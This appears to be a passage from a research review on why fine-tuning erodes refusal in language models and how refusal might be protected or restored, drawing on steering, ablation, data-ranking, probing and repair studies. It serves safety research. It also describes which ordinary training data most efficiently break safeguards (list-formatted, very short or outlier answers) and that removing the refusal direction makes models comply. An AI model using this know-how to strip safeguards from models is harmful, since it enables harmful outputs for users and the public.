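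Subtracting the vector during training should have the opposite effect, because it moves the model's predictions further from answers that show the trait. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics answers in Spanish, French and German. Subtracting the Spanish vector during training made the model answer in Spanish much more often afterwards. Subtraction also increased sycophancy in another experiment, but it failed when they subtracted an evil vector while training a model on obvious lies. They also reported an effect in a model trained to cheat at tasks, though that test used only eight questions and the rates of misbehaviour were very low.

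Steering and modules can suppress things the developer wants to keep. In one experiment by Grant and colleagues, all the evil answers were in capital letters, a harmless habit the model should still have been able to learn. The model wrote 99.4 per cent of its text in capitals after ordinary training, but only 50.8 per cent after training with steering. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an inoculation adapter erased the wanted trait in a test with dangerous advice about extreme sports. Ham and colleagues' module did not have this problem, perhaps because the harmful answers and the mathematics in their data were in separate examples. Separating harmful behaviour from wanted behaviour is probably harder when one answer contains both.

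### The effect of steering on refusal

Developers might use preventative steering against hallucination or sycophancy without checking how it affects refusal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on three models. They trained each model on data that taught one of the two traits while adding that trait's vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows what share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test the models complied with, and how much of the trait remained.

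| Model and trait | Compliance without steering | Compliance at strength 3 | Trait score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

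Steering along the hallucination vector preserved refusal far better than it prevented hallucination. Most of the gain in safety came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still scored above 96 per cent for hallucination, so reduced hallucination does not explain the gain.

Training on the hallucination data seems to have eroded refusal by itself, which may explain this result. Without steering, the same models complied much more often after that training than after training on the sycophancy data. Examples that teach a model to answer when it doesn't know may also teach it to answer when it should decline. If the hallucination vector makes a model readier to answer anything, adding it would reduce the mismatch over both refusing and making things up.

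Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, but they did not test whether adding the hallucination vector makes an untrained copy of the model refuse less. That test would show whether suppressed refusal caused their result.

The sycophancy results were mixed and varied between safety tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, compliance rose on HarmBench but fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent on the unsafe requests in another test, XSTest. For Qwen2.5-14B, compliance stayed level on HarmBench but rose from 42 to 59 per cent on XSTest. Even the hallucination results looked weaker on XSTest, where compliance levelled off at 25 to 30 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and 37 to 43 per cent for the larger one.

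Each figure comes from a single training run. With hallucination steering, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance fell to 14.5 per cent at strength 2.25 and then rose to 22.0 per cent at strength 3. That rise could be due to chance, as could the small changes with sycophancy steering. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall drop with hallucination steering, because compliance fell by at least 39 percentage points in all three models.

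### Removing a concept during training

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed a different method in 2025, concept ablation fine-tuning. As Riché and colleagues describe it, researchers first find directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. During training they remove whatever part of each activation lies along those directions. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the concept, each selected layer trains with

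$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h.$$

The researchers remove those directions within the model's computation, so the training error cannot pass back along them either. After training, the researchers stop removing them.

According to gradient theory, the effect of a training step depends on activation multiplied by mismatch. Concept ablation makes the activation zero in the layers where it operates, while a removable module makes the behaviour more active but the mismatch small. Both should therefore limit what the model learns about the concept.

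Riché and colleagues found that concept ablation did worse on average than inoculation adapters, inoculation prompts and preventative steering, though it did slightly better than inoculation prompts for traits that a prompt could not produce. This does not show that reducing mismatch generally works better than switching a representation off. They ablated directions at only three layers, so the model could have rebuilt the concept elsewhere, and they found those directions differently from Casademunt and colleagues. But the comparison does not support the idea that a representation must be inactive during training to be safe.

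Applying concept ablation to refusal would not separate the two explanations. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing the refusal direction makes models comply with harmful requests, so ablating it during training would remove both the representation and the mismatch.

Suppressing refusal during training protects it when the training targets are compliant answers, but leads the model to learn more of it when the targets are refusals. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that disables every refusal direction found so far and trains the model on refusals. With those directions disabled, the model tends to comply, so training has to build a new refusal mechanism that works without them to reduce the mismatch with the targets. Ham and colleagues use the same principle for their second adapter, which learns to refuse while the temporary module suppresses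 refusal.

### Whether harm is still represented

With refusal suppressed, the model still processes the harmful requests in the training data, but its own answer is now close to the target. Harmful input during training is therefore not enough to destroy refusal, even in large amounts, since the modules worked when every example was harmful.

What remains active inside the model is less clear. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in GPT-OSS, where the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.16. A model with suppressed refusal could therefore still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. But the relationship varies between models. In one of the four models in that study, refusal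 depended on broad moral content rather than on harm specifically.

The evidence for temporary suppression comes from outputs, losses and gradients, which cannot show whether the harm representation stays active. Researchers could test this by attaching the module, giving the model harmful requests and measuring its activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions. If both stayed strong and refusal still survived training, neither representation's activity could be what makes refusal fragile. If the refusal direction became inactive, either that inactivity or the missing mismatch could still explain the protection.

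An experiment could separate those two explanations by changing only the model's output during training and leaving its internal activations alone. Raising the probability of the words that open a helpful answer would reduce the mismatch, while the request would still activate the refusal direction. If refusal then survived as well as it does with a module, its representation would not have to be inactive during training for refusal to last.

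## Which ordinary training data erode refusal most

Wang and colleagues reworded harmless requests so that a model would refuse them. Other researchers leave existing data sets unchanged, rank the examples by how much damage each is likely to do, and train models on the highest-ranked ones. If refusal is easier to overwrite while it is active, the most damaging examples should be those that activate it. The highest-ranked harmless examples do cause far more damage than others, but the clearest thing they have in common is the form of their answers.

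### Similarity to harmful training

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the Alpaca examples that most weaken refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They started with ten harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. One of their methods compares the model's activations at the last token of each answer and picks the 100 Alpaca examples whose activations are closest to those of the harmful examples.

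The other method compares gradients. For each example $z$, they computed the gradient $g(z)$ of the loss on the first ten tokens of the answer. They also computed the average gradient for the harmful answers and for safe answers to the same ten requests, then ranked the examples by

$$g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

An example scores highly if a training step on it makes the harmful answers more likely, the safe answers less likely, or both.

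The safe answers were essential to the ranking. When He and colleagues left them out and ranked examples only by similarity to harmful answers, the 100 lowest-ranked examples did more damage than the 100 highest-ranked, with attack success rates of 53.1 and 46.6 per cent. On Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions, the rates were 47.9 and 4.9 per cent. With the safe answers included, the highest-ranked examples did more damage on both data sets, as gradient theory would predict.

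### Sensitive layers and outliers

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, scored each training example by how much closer its activations in a single layer were to those for harmful answers than to those for refusals. To choose the layer, they made the weights of one layer at a time 10 or 20 per cent larger or smaller and counted how often the model refused 110 harmless requests with alarming wording, such as "kill time". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing the 13th layer had the largest effect.

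Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, needed no harmful examples to find outliers. They scored each example by the inner product of its gradient with itself. For a single layer and token, this equals $(h \cdot h)(\delta \cdot \delta)$, the squared size of the activations times the squared size of the errors. The score is therefore high when the model gives the answer a low probability, whether or not the reason has anything to do with refusal.

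The table shows results after training on Alpaca. The percentages are attack success rates, and the last row gives average harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Ranking | Model and number of examples | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, activations | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 | 71.0% | 13.0% | – |
| He and colleagues, gradients | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
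| Li and colleagues, one layer | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1,000 | 52.0% | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| Guan and colleagues, outliers | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 | 3.47 | 1.13 | – |

Before fine-tuning, the Llama 3 model complied with 11.3 per cent of the harmful requests, so fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked examples made it safer. It also made Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 safer.

### Overlap with the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, varied the safety training instead. They taught Llama 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion weights to follow instructions and to refuse, using 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. The safety examples were either the most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar, or chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on dialogue summaries.

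In all eight comparisons, the model with the least similar safety data gave the fewest harmful outputs after fine-tuning. The gap was largest for the larger model trained on summaries, at 80.3 versus 70.0 per cent. But fine-tuning probably did not cause the whole gap, because even before it, the larger models averaged 16.7 per cent harmful outputs with 5,000 similar safety examples and 10.3 per cent with dissimilar ones. Random safety data gave the worst result in three of the eight comparisons, which is unexpected if damage rises steadily with similarity.

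Kim, Kwak and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. Of three instruction collections, ORCA was the most similar to a public safety data set, and training on it left the attack success rate at 0.2 per cent or less, compared with 16.0 per cent for Dolly and 18.5 per cent for Alpaca. But all three similarities were close to zero, so they probably explain little in either direction.

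Even a reliable effect of overlap would be weak evidence about activation, because Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity in a model with no safety training, which had no trained refusal for the data to activate.

### Testing the rankings side by side

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compared these rankings with one of their own. To build it, they trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. An example scores highly if one training step on it moves the weights more towards the harmful copy than towards the safe one. This is similar to the safety gradient score.

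For each ranking, they took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the top of the list to the bottom, and trained an adapter on each. The table gives attack success rates for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked groups from Alpaca.

| Ranking | Qwen3-8B, highest / lowest | Llama-3.1-8B, highest / lowest | Llama-2-7B, highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, activations | 8.7% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 42.0% | 10.9% / 1.5% |
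| He and colleagues, gradients | 2.4% / 5.8% | 33.1% / 26.7% | 5.3% / 6.0% |
| Guan and colleagues, outliers | 2.9% / 25.8% | 77.3% / 38.9% | 3.6% / 4.7% |
| Li and colleagues, one layer | 13.8% / 2.0% | 64.7% / 4.9% | 0.7% / 2.4% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 50.9% / 3.3% | 65.8% / 0.4% | 30.0% / 0.2% |

In six of the twelve cases for the older rankings, the lowest-ranked group did more damage than the highest-ranked. Some of these failures were on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model on which two of the rankings had originally worked. The original experiments on that model trained all the weights on only 100 examples, so a ranking that can pick out a few extreme examples may not sort a whole data set correctly.

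The new ranking separates the groups much better, but it depends on where in training the researchers compute the gradients. They chose a point where the model's safety was especially sensitive to small changes. When they used a less sensitive point, the attack success rate for the highest-ranked group from Dolly fell from 71.3 to 38.4 per cent on Qwen3-8B. A developer with a new model would have to find a suitable point before using the ranking.

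### Lists and answer length

He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by activation, and every example at the top had an answer written as a list or bullet points. To test whether the format mattered, they rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The attack success rate after training rose from 13.0 to 55.5 per cent. The questions and the substance of the answers were the same, so the format must have caused the increase.

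They suggest that these answers teach the model to open with something other than a refusal. If the model learns to begin with "1." whatever the request, it may do the same for a harmful one. It can learn this habit even if no request in the training data activates refusal. The results with prompt templates were similar, in that a way of answering learned in one context carried over to harmful requests.

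Li and colleagues found the same kind of answer at the top of their ranking. For Llama 3, the 1,000 highest-ranked answers averaged 354 tokens, compared with 138 for Alpaca as a whole and 47 for the 1,000 lowest-ranked. About half of the highest-ranked answers went point by point, compared with only 4 of the lowest-ranked. They compared these groups with random examples but did not match them for length or format, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from anything other than length or format. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that risky examples tend to be open-ended questions with longer answers.

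Very short answers can be just as damaging. More than 90 per cent of the examples chosen using the plain outlier score had exceptionally short answers, and Guan and colleagues found that random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens also made the model much more harmful. Such answers train only the opening of a reply, which usually determines whether the model refuses.

They then adjusted the score to favour longer answers, and the selected examples did even more damage, so short answers can't fully explain the outlier result. But the adjustment may have selected more lists, and they didn't control for format separately.

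Wang, Zhang and colleagues scaled the update to each part of the model to the same size, so that short answers with large gradients would not dominate. Without this step, their ranking did not match attack success rates, which on Dolly were 13.1 per cent for the highest group and 41.3 per cent for the middle group.

### Do the damaging examples activate refusal?

We can't use most of these rankings to determine whether activating a model's safety behaviour during training makes that behaviour easier to overwrite, because the rankings depend heavily on the answer in each training example. An activation recorded at the end of an answer shows what the model represents after reading that answer, but not whether the model was inclined to refuse when it had read only the request.

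DataShield comes closest to measuring refusal. Zhang and colleagues compute a "compliance direction" by averaging the activations over harmful answers and subtracting the average over refusals of the same requests. They then rank training examples by how far each one shifts along that direction. A high score means that the example resembles compliance, but it could be a harmless list of holiday ideas or an answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse.

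GradSafe, one of the methods Li and colleagues used for comparison, ignores the training answers. It pairs each request with the single word "Sure" and checks whether the resulting gradient resembles those for harmful requests. If training on requests that resemble harmful ones erodes refusal most, ranking examples by this similarity should work well.

GradSafe gave inconsistent results. On Alpaca, the most harmful-looking requests did less damage than the least harmful-looking ones in all three models. For Llama 3.1, the attack success rate was 7.5 per cent with the most harmful-looking requests and 41.0 per cent with the least. On Dolly, the most harmful-looking requests did more damage in all three models, by 5 to 23 percentage points. Perhaps some harmful-sounding requests in Alpaca come with cautious answers, which would reinforce refusal. GradSafe could not detect this because it does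 not use the answers.

A better test would measure how strongly each training request activates the refusal direction before the answer begins, then compare requests with high and low activation whose answers have the same length and format. Few everyday requests are likely to activate it strongly, so it would help to write some specifically to do so.

### Mathematics and other unrelated data

Training on mathematics, which should leave refusal dormant, has had very different effects in different experiments. In the opening experiment, the model trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems complied with only 3 per cent of harmful requests. When He et al. trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 problems from a similar collection, GSM8K, the attack success rate rose from zero to 41.0 per cent. This was about three times the rate for 100 random Alpaca examples, though it varied widely between runs (standard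 deviation 17.5 points).

The training raised the model's accuracy in mathematics only from 18.4 to 21.0 per cent. Training on the 100 problems that the gradient method ranked lowest gave an accuracy of 19.2 per cent and an attack success rate of 19.4 per cent. The activation method got the order wrong, with an attack success rate of 18.3 per cent for its highest-ranked problems and 47.3 per cent for its lowest-ranked.

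Li and colleagues filtered larger specialised data sets, each with 10,000 examples of programming, medical questions or mathematics. They removed either a random fifth of the examples or the fifth their method ranked as most dangerous. For Llama 3, removing the fifth ranked as most dangerous lowered the attack success rate from 28.0 to 22.0 per cent for programming, but only from 29.3 to 28.8 per cent for medical questions and from 18.8 to 18.0 per cent for mathematics. Either the damage from the medical and mathematics data was spread over many examples, or the ranking failed to find the ones responsible.

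Filtering has also helped at a much larger scale. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ranked all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public collection for turning base models into assistants, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. To limit the computation, they calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. An automated attack on refusals succeeded up to 22 per cent less often against models trained without the highest-ranked 20 per cent of examples, and these models largely kept their other abilities.

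The removed examples included arithmetic word problems, failed attempts to use software tools, and plain programming tasks. Models rarely have a reason to refuse any of these, and the examples look very unlike requests that activate refusal. Reddy and colleagues did not test each type separately, so each is only a suspected cause of the erosion.

### How much the training settings explain

Some of the damage from unrelated data comes from the training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues found that at the learning rate He and colleagues used, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the attack success rate stayed high however long they trained, while at a lower learning rate it fell from 15.6 to 8.6 per cent with more passes through the data. Larger batches also helped, as did accumulating gradients over several batches before each step.

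They also tried weight averaging, which replaces the latest weights with a running average over training. The table shows attack success rates on plain harmful requests, then on requests disguised to get past refusal, for three models fine-tuned on Dolly.

| Model and test | Ordinary settings | Better settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, plain | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
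| Qwen2.5-3B, plain | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3, plain | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, disguised | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, disguised | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3, disguised | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |

Better settings cut measured compliance with plain requests by about 60 to 80 per cent, and averaging cut it by more than 80 per cent. Disguised requests still often succeeded, though many may also have worked before fine-tuning.

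Kim, Kwak and colleagues say that averaging weights helps retain safety knowledge from the original model, but their published formula makes this explanation hard to accept. With the setting that worked best, each step keeps a quarter of the old average and takes three quarters from the current weights, so after ten steps the starting average makes up less than a millionth of the new one. The benefit they measured may be real, but either it has another cause or the formula doesn't describe what they ran.

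In another experiment, which bears more directly on dormant refusal, they added random noise to a model's weights without using any training data. At a certain level of noise the model lost its safety behaviour, while the quality of its ordinary answers declined only slowly. Refusal can therefore fail just because the weights have changed, even when no training input activates it and no training target contradicts it.

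During training, safety also depends on how far the weights move, but not in proportion. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, the weights at first moved quickly towards those of the harmful copy, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score fell below 1. The small worked example of gradient descent showed the same pattern. Gentler training settings may protect a model by keeping it from reaching the point where the score drops sharply.

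Training settings do not explain all the differences between datasets. In each ranking study, the researchers trained the highest-ranked and random groups in the same way, so the gaps between them must come from the data. ORCA's near-zero result came from the same study as the 16 to 18 per cent results for Dolly and Alpaca.

### Training until the model is good at the task

Companies fine-tune models to make them better at something, so a model's safety after fine-tuning matters less if it has learned almost nothing. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked safety and accuracy together. They trained adapters for four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on school mathematics, multiple-choice science, longer science questions and yes-or-no reading questions. After each of five passes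 through the data, they measured accuracy and gave the model 1,840 unsafe requests.

Harmful replies generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common. Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, so a company would most likely use the model from that point. By then, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, ended up more harmful on average. Experiments that stop early can therefore exaggerate the lasting damage from unrelated data.

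Some of the apparent loss of refusal was also measurement error. After training on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, models sometimes answered unsafe requests with a single letter or word. The automatic judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness scores rose as replies became less coherent, so a model that had partly lost the ability to hold a conversation could appear to have stopped refusing.

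## Whether refusal is erased or only disconnected

A model that stops refusing may have lost the mechanism that produced its refusals, or it may still have the mechanism but harmful requests no longer activate it. Its replies look the same either way, just as the mice given anisomycin seemed to have lost their fear until light activated the right neurons. If the mechanism remains, a small change might reconnect it, but otherwise a developer would have to teach the model to refuse again.

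Based on gradient theory, whether refusal is erased or only disconnected could depend on the type of training data. Data that leave a refusal feature dormant can change the weights upstream of it but not the weights that take it as input, so they should mainly disconnect refusal from its inputs. Data that activate the feature and contradict refusal can also change the downstream weights that turn the feature into a refusal.

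### Drift of the refusal direction

The refusal direction is a difference between average activations, so researchers can recompute it at any point in training. If $r_0$ is the original direction at some layer and $r_t$ is the direction after some training, the drift shows in their cosine similarity,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r_0 \cdot r_t}{\lVert r_0\rVert\,\lVert r_t\rVert},$$

which falls from 1 as the direction moves.

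Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction in three chat models while training them on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday Alpaca instructions. The direction drifted in all three, most sharply during the first of ten passes through the data. In the two Llama models, the drift was larger in deeper layers. In Qwen2, it was larger in the middle layers, though it was also large near the output.

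To test whether drift makes models less safe, researchers added a penalty to the training loss. They measured how far the original model's activation pointed along the refusal direction at each token of the target answers, then penalised any departure from that value during training. The table gives attack success rates averaged over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of disguised ones. The last column shows the results when a stronger penalty was applied early in training and then removed.

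| Model | Before training | No penalty | Mild penalty throughout | Strong penalty early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

The penalty also reduced the drift, and it had little effect on how well the models learned to reason. This supports Du and colleagues' view that drift causes part of the loss of safety. But a penalty along any direction might restrain the activations enough to help, and their main comparisons do not include a penalty along a random direction. The mild penalty made little difference on Llama 3.

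The cosine has another weakness as a measure of erasure. The direction is calculated by subtracting the model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones. This difference includes the model's readiness to refuse if it still refuses harmful requests, but only other differences, such as the subject of the request, if it complies with everything. The direction could therefore change a lot even if the layers that turned the original direction into a refusal still worked.

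Asif and Amiri separate three changes that a single cosine would mix. They start from the cone of refusal directions in the original model, described by a matrix $B_0$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors.

The first change is drift of the activations, in which harmful requests no longer activate the original directions as strongly. If $h$ is the activation for a harmful request, $\lVert B_0^\top h\rVert$ measures that strength. The second is altered geometry, in which the cone itself moves. They recompute the cone after some training, call its matrix $B_t$, and calculate

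$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^\top B_t\rVert_*,$$

where the starred norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The result is 0 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 1 if they are completely perpendicular. The third is interference, the share of a training-driven change in activation, $\Delta h$, that falls inside the original refusal space:

$$\frac{\lVert B_0 B_0^\top \Delta h\rVert}{\lVert \Delta h\rVert}.$$

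They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples. As the attack success rate climbed, harmful requests activated the original cone less and less, the cone moved steadily, and interference rose sharply. The weaker activation is consistent with disconnection, but the cone's movement suggests that the refusal mechanism changed too. Gradient theory predicts the interference because the training paired harmful requests with compliant answers.

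Everything changed together, so these measurements can't show which change caused the loss. The paper's training method, RefusalGuard, gives somewhat better evidence. It learns small edits to the activations and penalises the part of each edit that lies in the refusal space. After training on the same ten examples with RefusalGuard, the model complied with 0.9 per cent of one set of harmful requests, compared with 70.5 per cent after training an ordinary adapter. Learned edits without the penalty damaged refusal much as the adapter did, so the penalty probably made the difference. However, RefusalGuard reduced accuracy on school mathematics, which was 67 per cent instead of 76.

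### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can stop refusing and still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models used for programming on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

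In the late layers, the AUC stayed above 0.97 in all three models, almost the same as before the harmful training. Yet the models now complied with 98.5, 97.0 and 97.5 per cent of harmful test requests.

The probes cannot show that the safety mechanism survived and only its connection to the output broke, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. They trained a new probe for each version of each model, and a new probe can use any pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. That pattern may differ from the one the original model used to decide whether to refuse, and the model may not use the new pattern at all. Harmful and harmless requests also contain different words, which a model has to represent to answer them, so a probe might separate the requests by their words alone.

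Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained each probe once, on the original model, and applied it unchanged after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across six models, so much of the original pattern remained.

For comparison, a classifier that only counted the words in each request reached about 0.84. The probe reached 0.91 to 0.94 on three base models without safety training, and 0.95 to 0.98 on the safety-trained models built from them. Most of what the probe detects therefore comes from ordinary pretraining, so the survival of that signal is very weak evidence about refusal.

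The same probes still mostly ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but their scores had shifted overall. With the cut-off set on the original model, the probes classified no more than 60 per cent of requests correctly in 49 of 72 measurements. If the later layers also respond only when a signal passes a fixed level, a shift like this could stop a model from refusing without removing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the later layers work that way.

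Refusal can also fail after it has begun. When Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on another harmful data set, they found 100 test requests to which the model still had a probability above 0.6 of starting its reply with a refusal. For 74 of them, it went on to produce harmful content. Part of the old behaviour remained, but it no longer controlled the rest of the reply.

### Where the damage falls

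Probes read a model without changing it, but Lee and colleagues also intervened. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text and, at one chosen layer, replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for each token of the reply. The layers above that layer kept their damaged weights.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, refusal came back abruptly when the original model's activations replaced the trained model's at about layer 15 or 17. Activations from a harmless prompt had almost no effect. The upper layers could therefore still produce a refusal when they received the right input, even though training had changed their weights too. This is the best evidence that refusal in these models was disconnected, at least in part. The evidence is weaker for replacements near the output, where the original activations already contain most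 of the decision to refuse.

Freezing the lower layers during training did not protect refusal, although it should have if the important damage is in those layers. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and trained the rest on 100 harmful examples. The model then refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests, down from 92 to 96 per cent before training. Freezing also failed in the other five models, each frozen to the depth measured for that model.

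They then repeated the replacement test on the Llama model with frozen layers. Refusal now returned only at layer 27 or 28. The frozen layers were identical to the original, so the signal reaching layer 18 was intact, and training had broken how the upper layers used it. Training can therefore damage refusal before or after layer 18, depending on which weights it can change, so locating the failure in one run doesn't show where it would occur in another.

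The position of the trainable layers still had some effect. When only the top one or two layers could change, four models refused at most 13 per cent of harmful requests, while two OLMo models refused between 33 and 96 per cent. Freezing layers also helped against small amounts of harmful data. The Llama model kept most of its refusals after ten harmful examples but had lost them by 25 examples.

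Counting refusals alone understates how much freezing layers helped. With frozen layers, a separate safety classifier labelled fewer replies unsafe in all six models. The drop was clearest in OLMo-2-13B, from about 90 per cent to between 23 and 63 per cent. Many of the safe replies contained a legal or ethical warning but none of the stock phrases counted as refusals.

Training on harmless data may also weaken the input to the layers that produce refusal. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared Llama-2-7b-chat with a version that others had fine-tuned on medical data. When reading harmful requests, the medical model added about a quarter less to its activations along the refusal direction at layer 13. Almost all of this loss came from changes in the activations that earlier layers passed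 on, rather than from changes in layer 13's own weights.

Dormant training should produce this pattern, but the medical model had lost only part of its refusal. It complied with 28.8 per cent of a set of harmful medical requests, and some elaborate attacks also succeeded, but it refused all the plain harmful requests in the general test. The measurement used the same kind of plain, general request and comes from a single model.

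### Bringing refusal back

If refusal is only disconnected, a modest repair should restore it faster than a model could learn it from scratch. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea in models small enough to examine internally. One model first learned to count mainly the letter *a* in a string and was then trained to count the letter *b*. In some of the new training data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one.

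After that training, the model seemed unable to count *a*, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability. Jain and colleagues called the small addition a wrapper because it changed how the model used an existing ability without removing it.

They also trained language models to write short stories with plot twists and then trained them to stop. Two of these models then used twists in only 12 per cent of stories, the same share as a model never trained on twists. After all three were trained on stories with twists for 30 steps, the first two used them in 56 and 44 per cent of stories, and the third in 31 per cent. The faster relearning suggests that some of the old ability had survived, and the comparison with a model that never had it makes the evidence much stronger.

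Jain and colleagues described safety training as a wrapper, a thin layer that covered harmful abilities and that later training could easily remove. More recent work instead describes refusal as the older ability and later training as the layer that covers it.

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that refusal is disconnected rather than erased in models trained to reason at length. The four main models they tested gave harmful replies to 23 to 45 per cent of requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test. Adding safety instructions or examples of refusal to the prompt lowered the rate. For the smaller of two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 45 per cent to between 23 and 34 per cent, but accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 92 per cent to between 81 and 87 per cent.

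Li and colleagues then looked for neurons that were important for reasoning but not for handling harmful requests. Removing those neurons made two models clearly safer, while removing a random fifth of all neurons had no effect. They conclude that strong reasoning activity had masked refusal. They then trained adapters for 300 steps to make each full model's activations on harmful requests resemble those of its pruned copy. Harmful replies on JailbreakBench fell to at most 1 per cent in all four models, and mathematics accuracy fell by no more than 2 points.

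The repair works well, but whether it uncovered an old refusal mechanism is less clear. Li and colleagues note that the R1-distilled models did not start from safety-trained models, so they may have had no refusal training to hide. OpenThinker-7B is a better case because it came from a model that already refused, and its rate fell from 43 per cent to zero. Even so, a safety instruction could work through the model's general ability to follow instructions, without any hidden refusal mechanism.

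The pruning test has its own problem, because the researchers chose how many neurons to remove by checking safety on JailbreakBench, one of the two benchmarks on which they then reported the improvement. They also used data from the other benchmark to decide which neurons to keep. The adapters reduced harmful replies on a third benchmark, from between 8 and 27 per cent to between 2 and 5, so the repair was not just a result of these choices. But nobody made the comparison that Jain and colleagues made, by giving the same 300 steps to a similar model that had never learned to refuse.

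Chhabra and colleagues restored refusal without any further training. They added the original model's refusal direction to the weights of the fine-tuned model:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r_0 r_0^\top \tilde W,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\tilde W$ is the part of $W$ most active on harmful requests. The change therefore strengthens refusal mainly when a request resembles those. In a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on finance, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 21 per cent to zero, and the success of one automated attack fell from 66 to 1 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The gains were smaller for Llama 2 models fine-tuned on law and finance, where the same attack still succeeded 43 and 47 per cent of the time.

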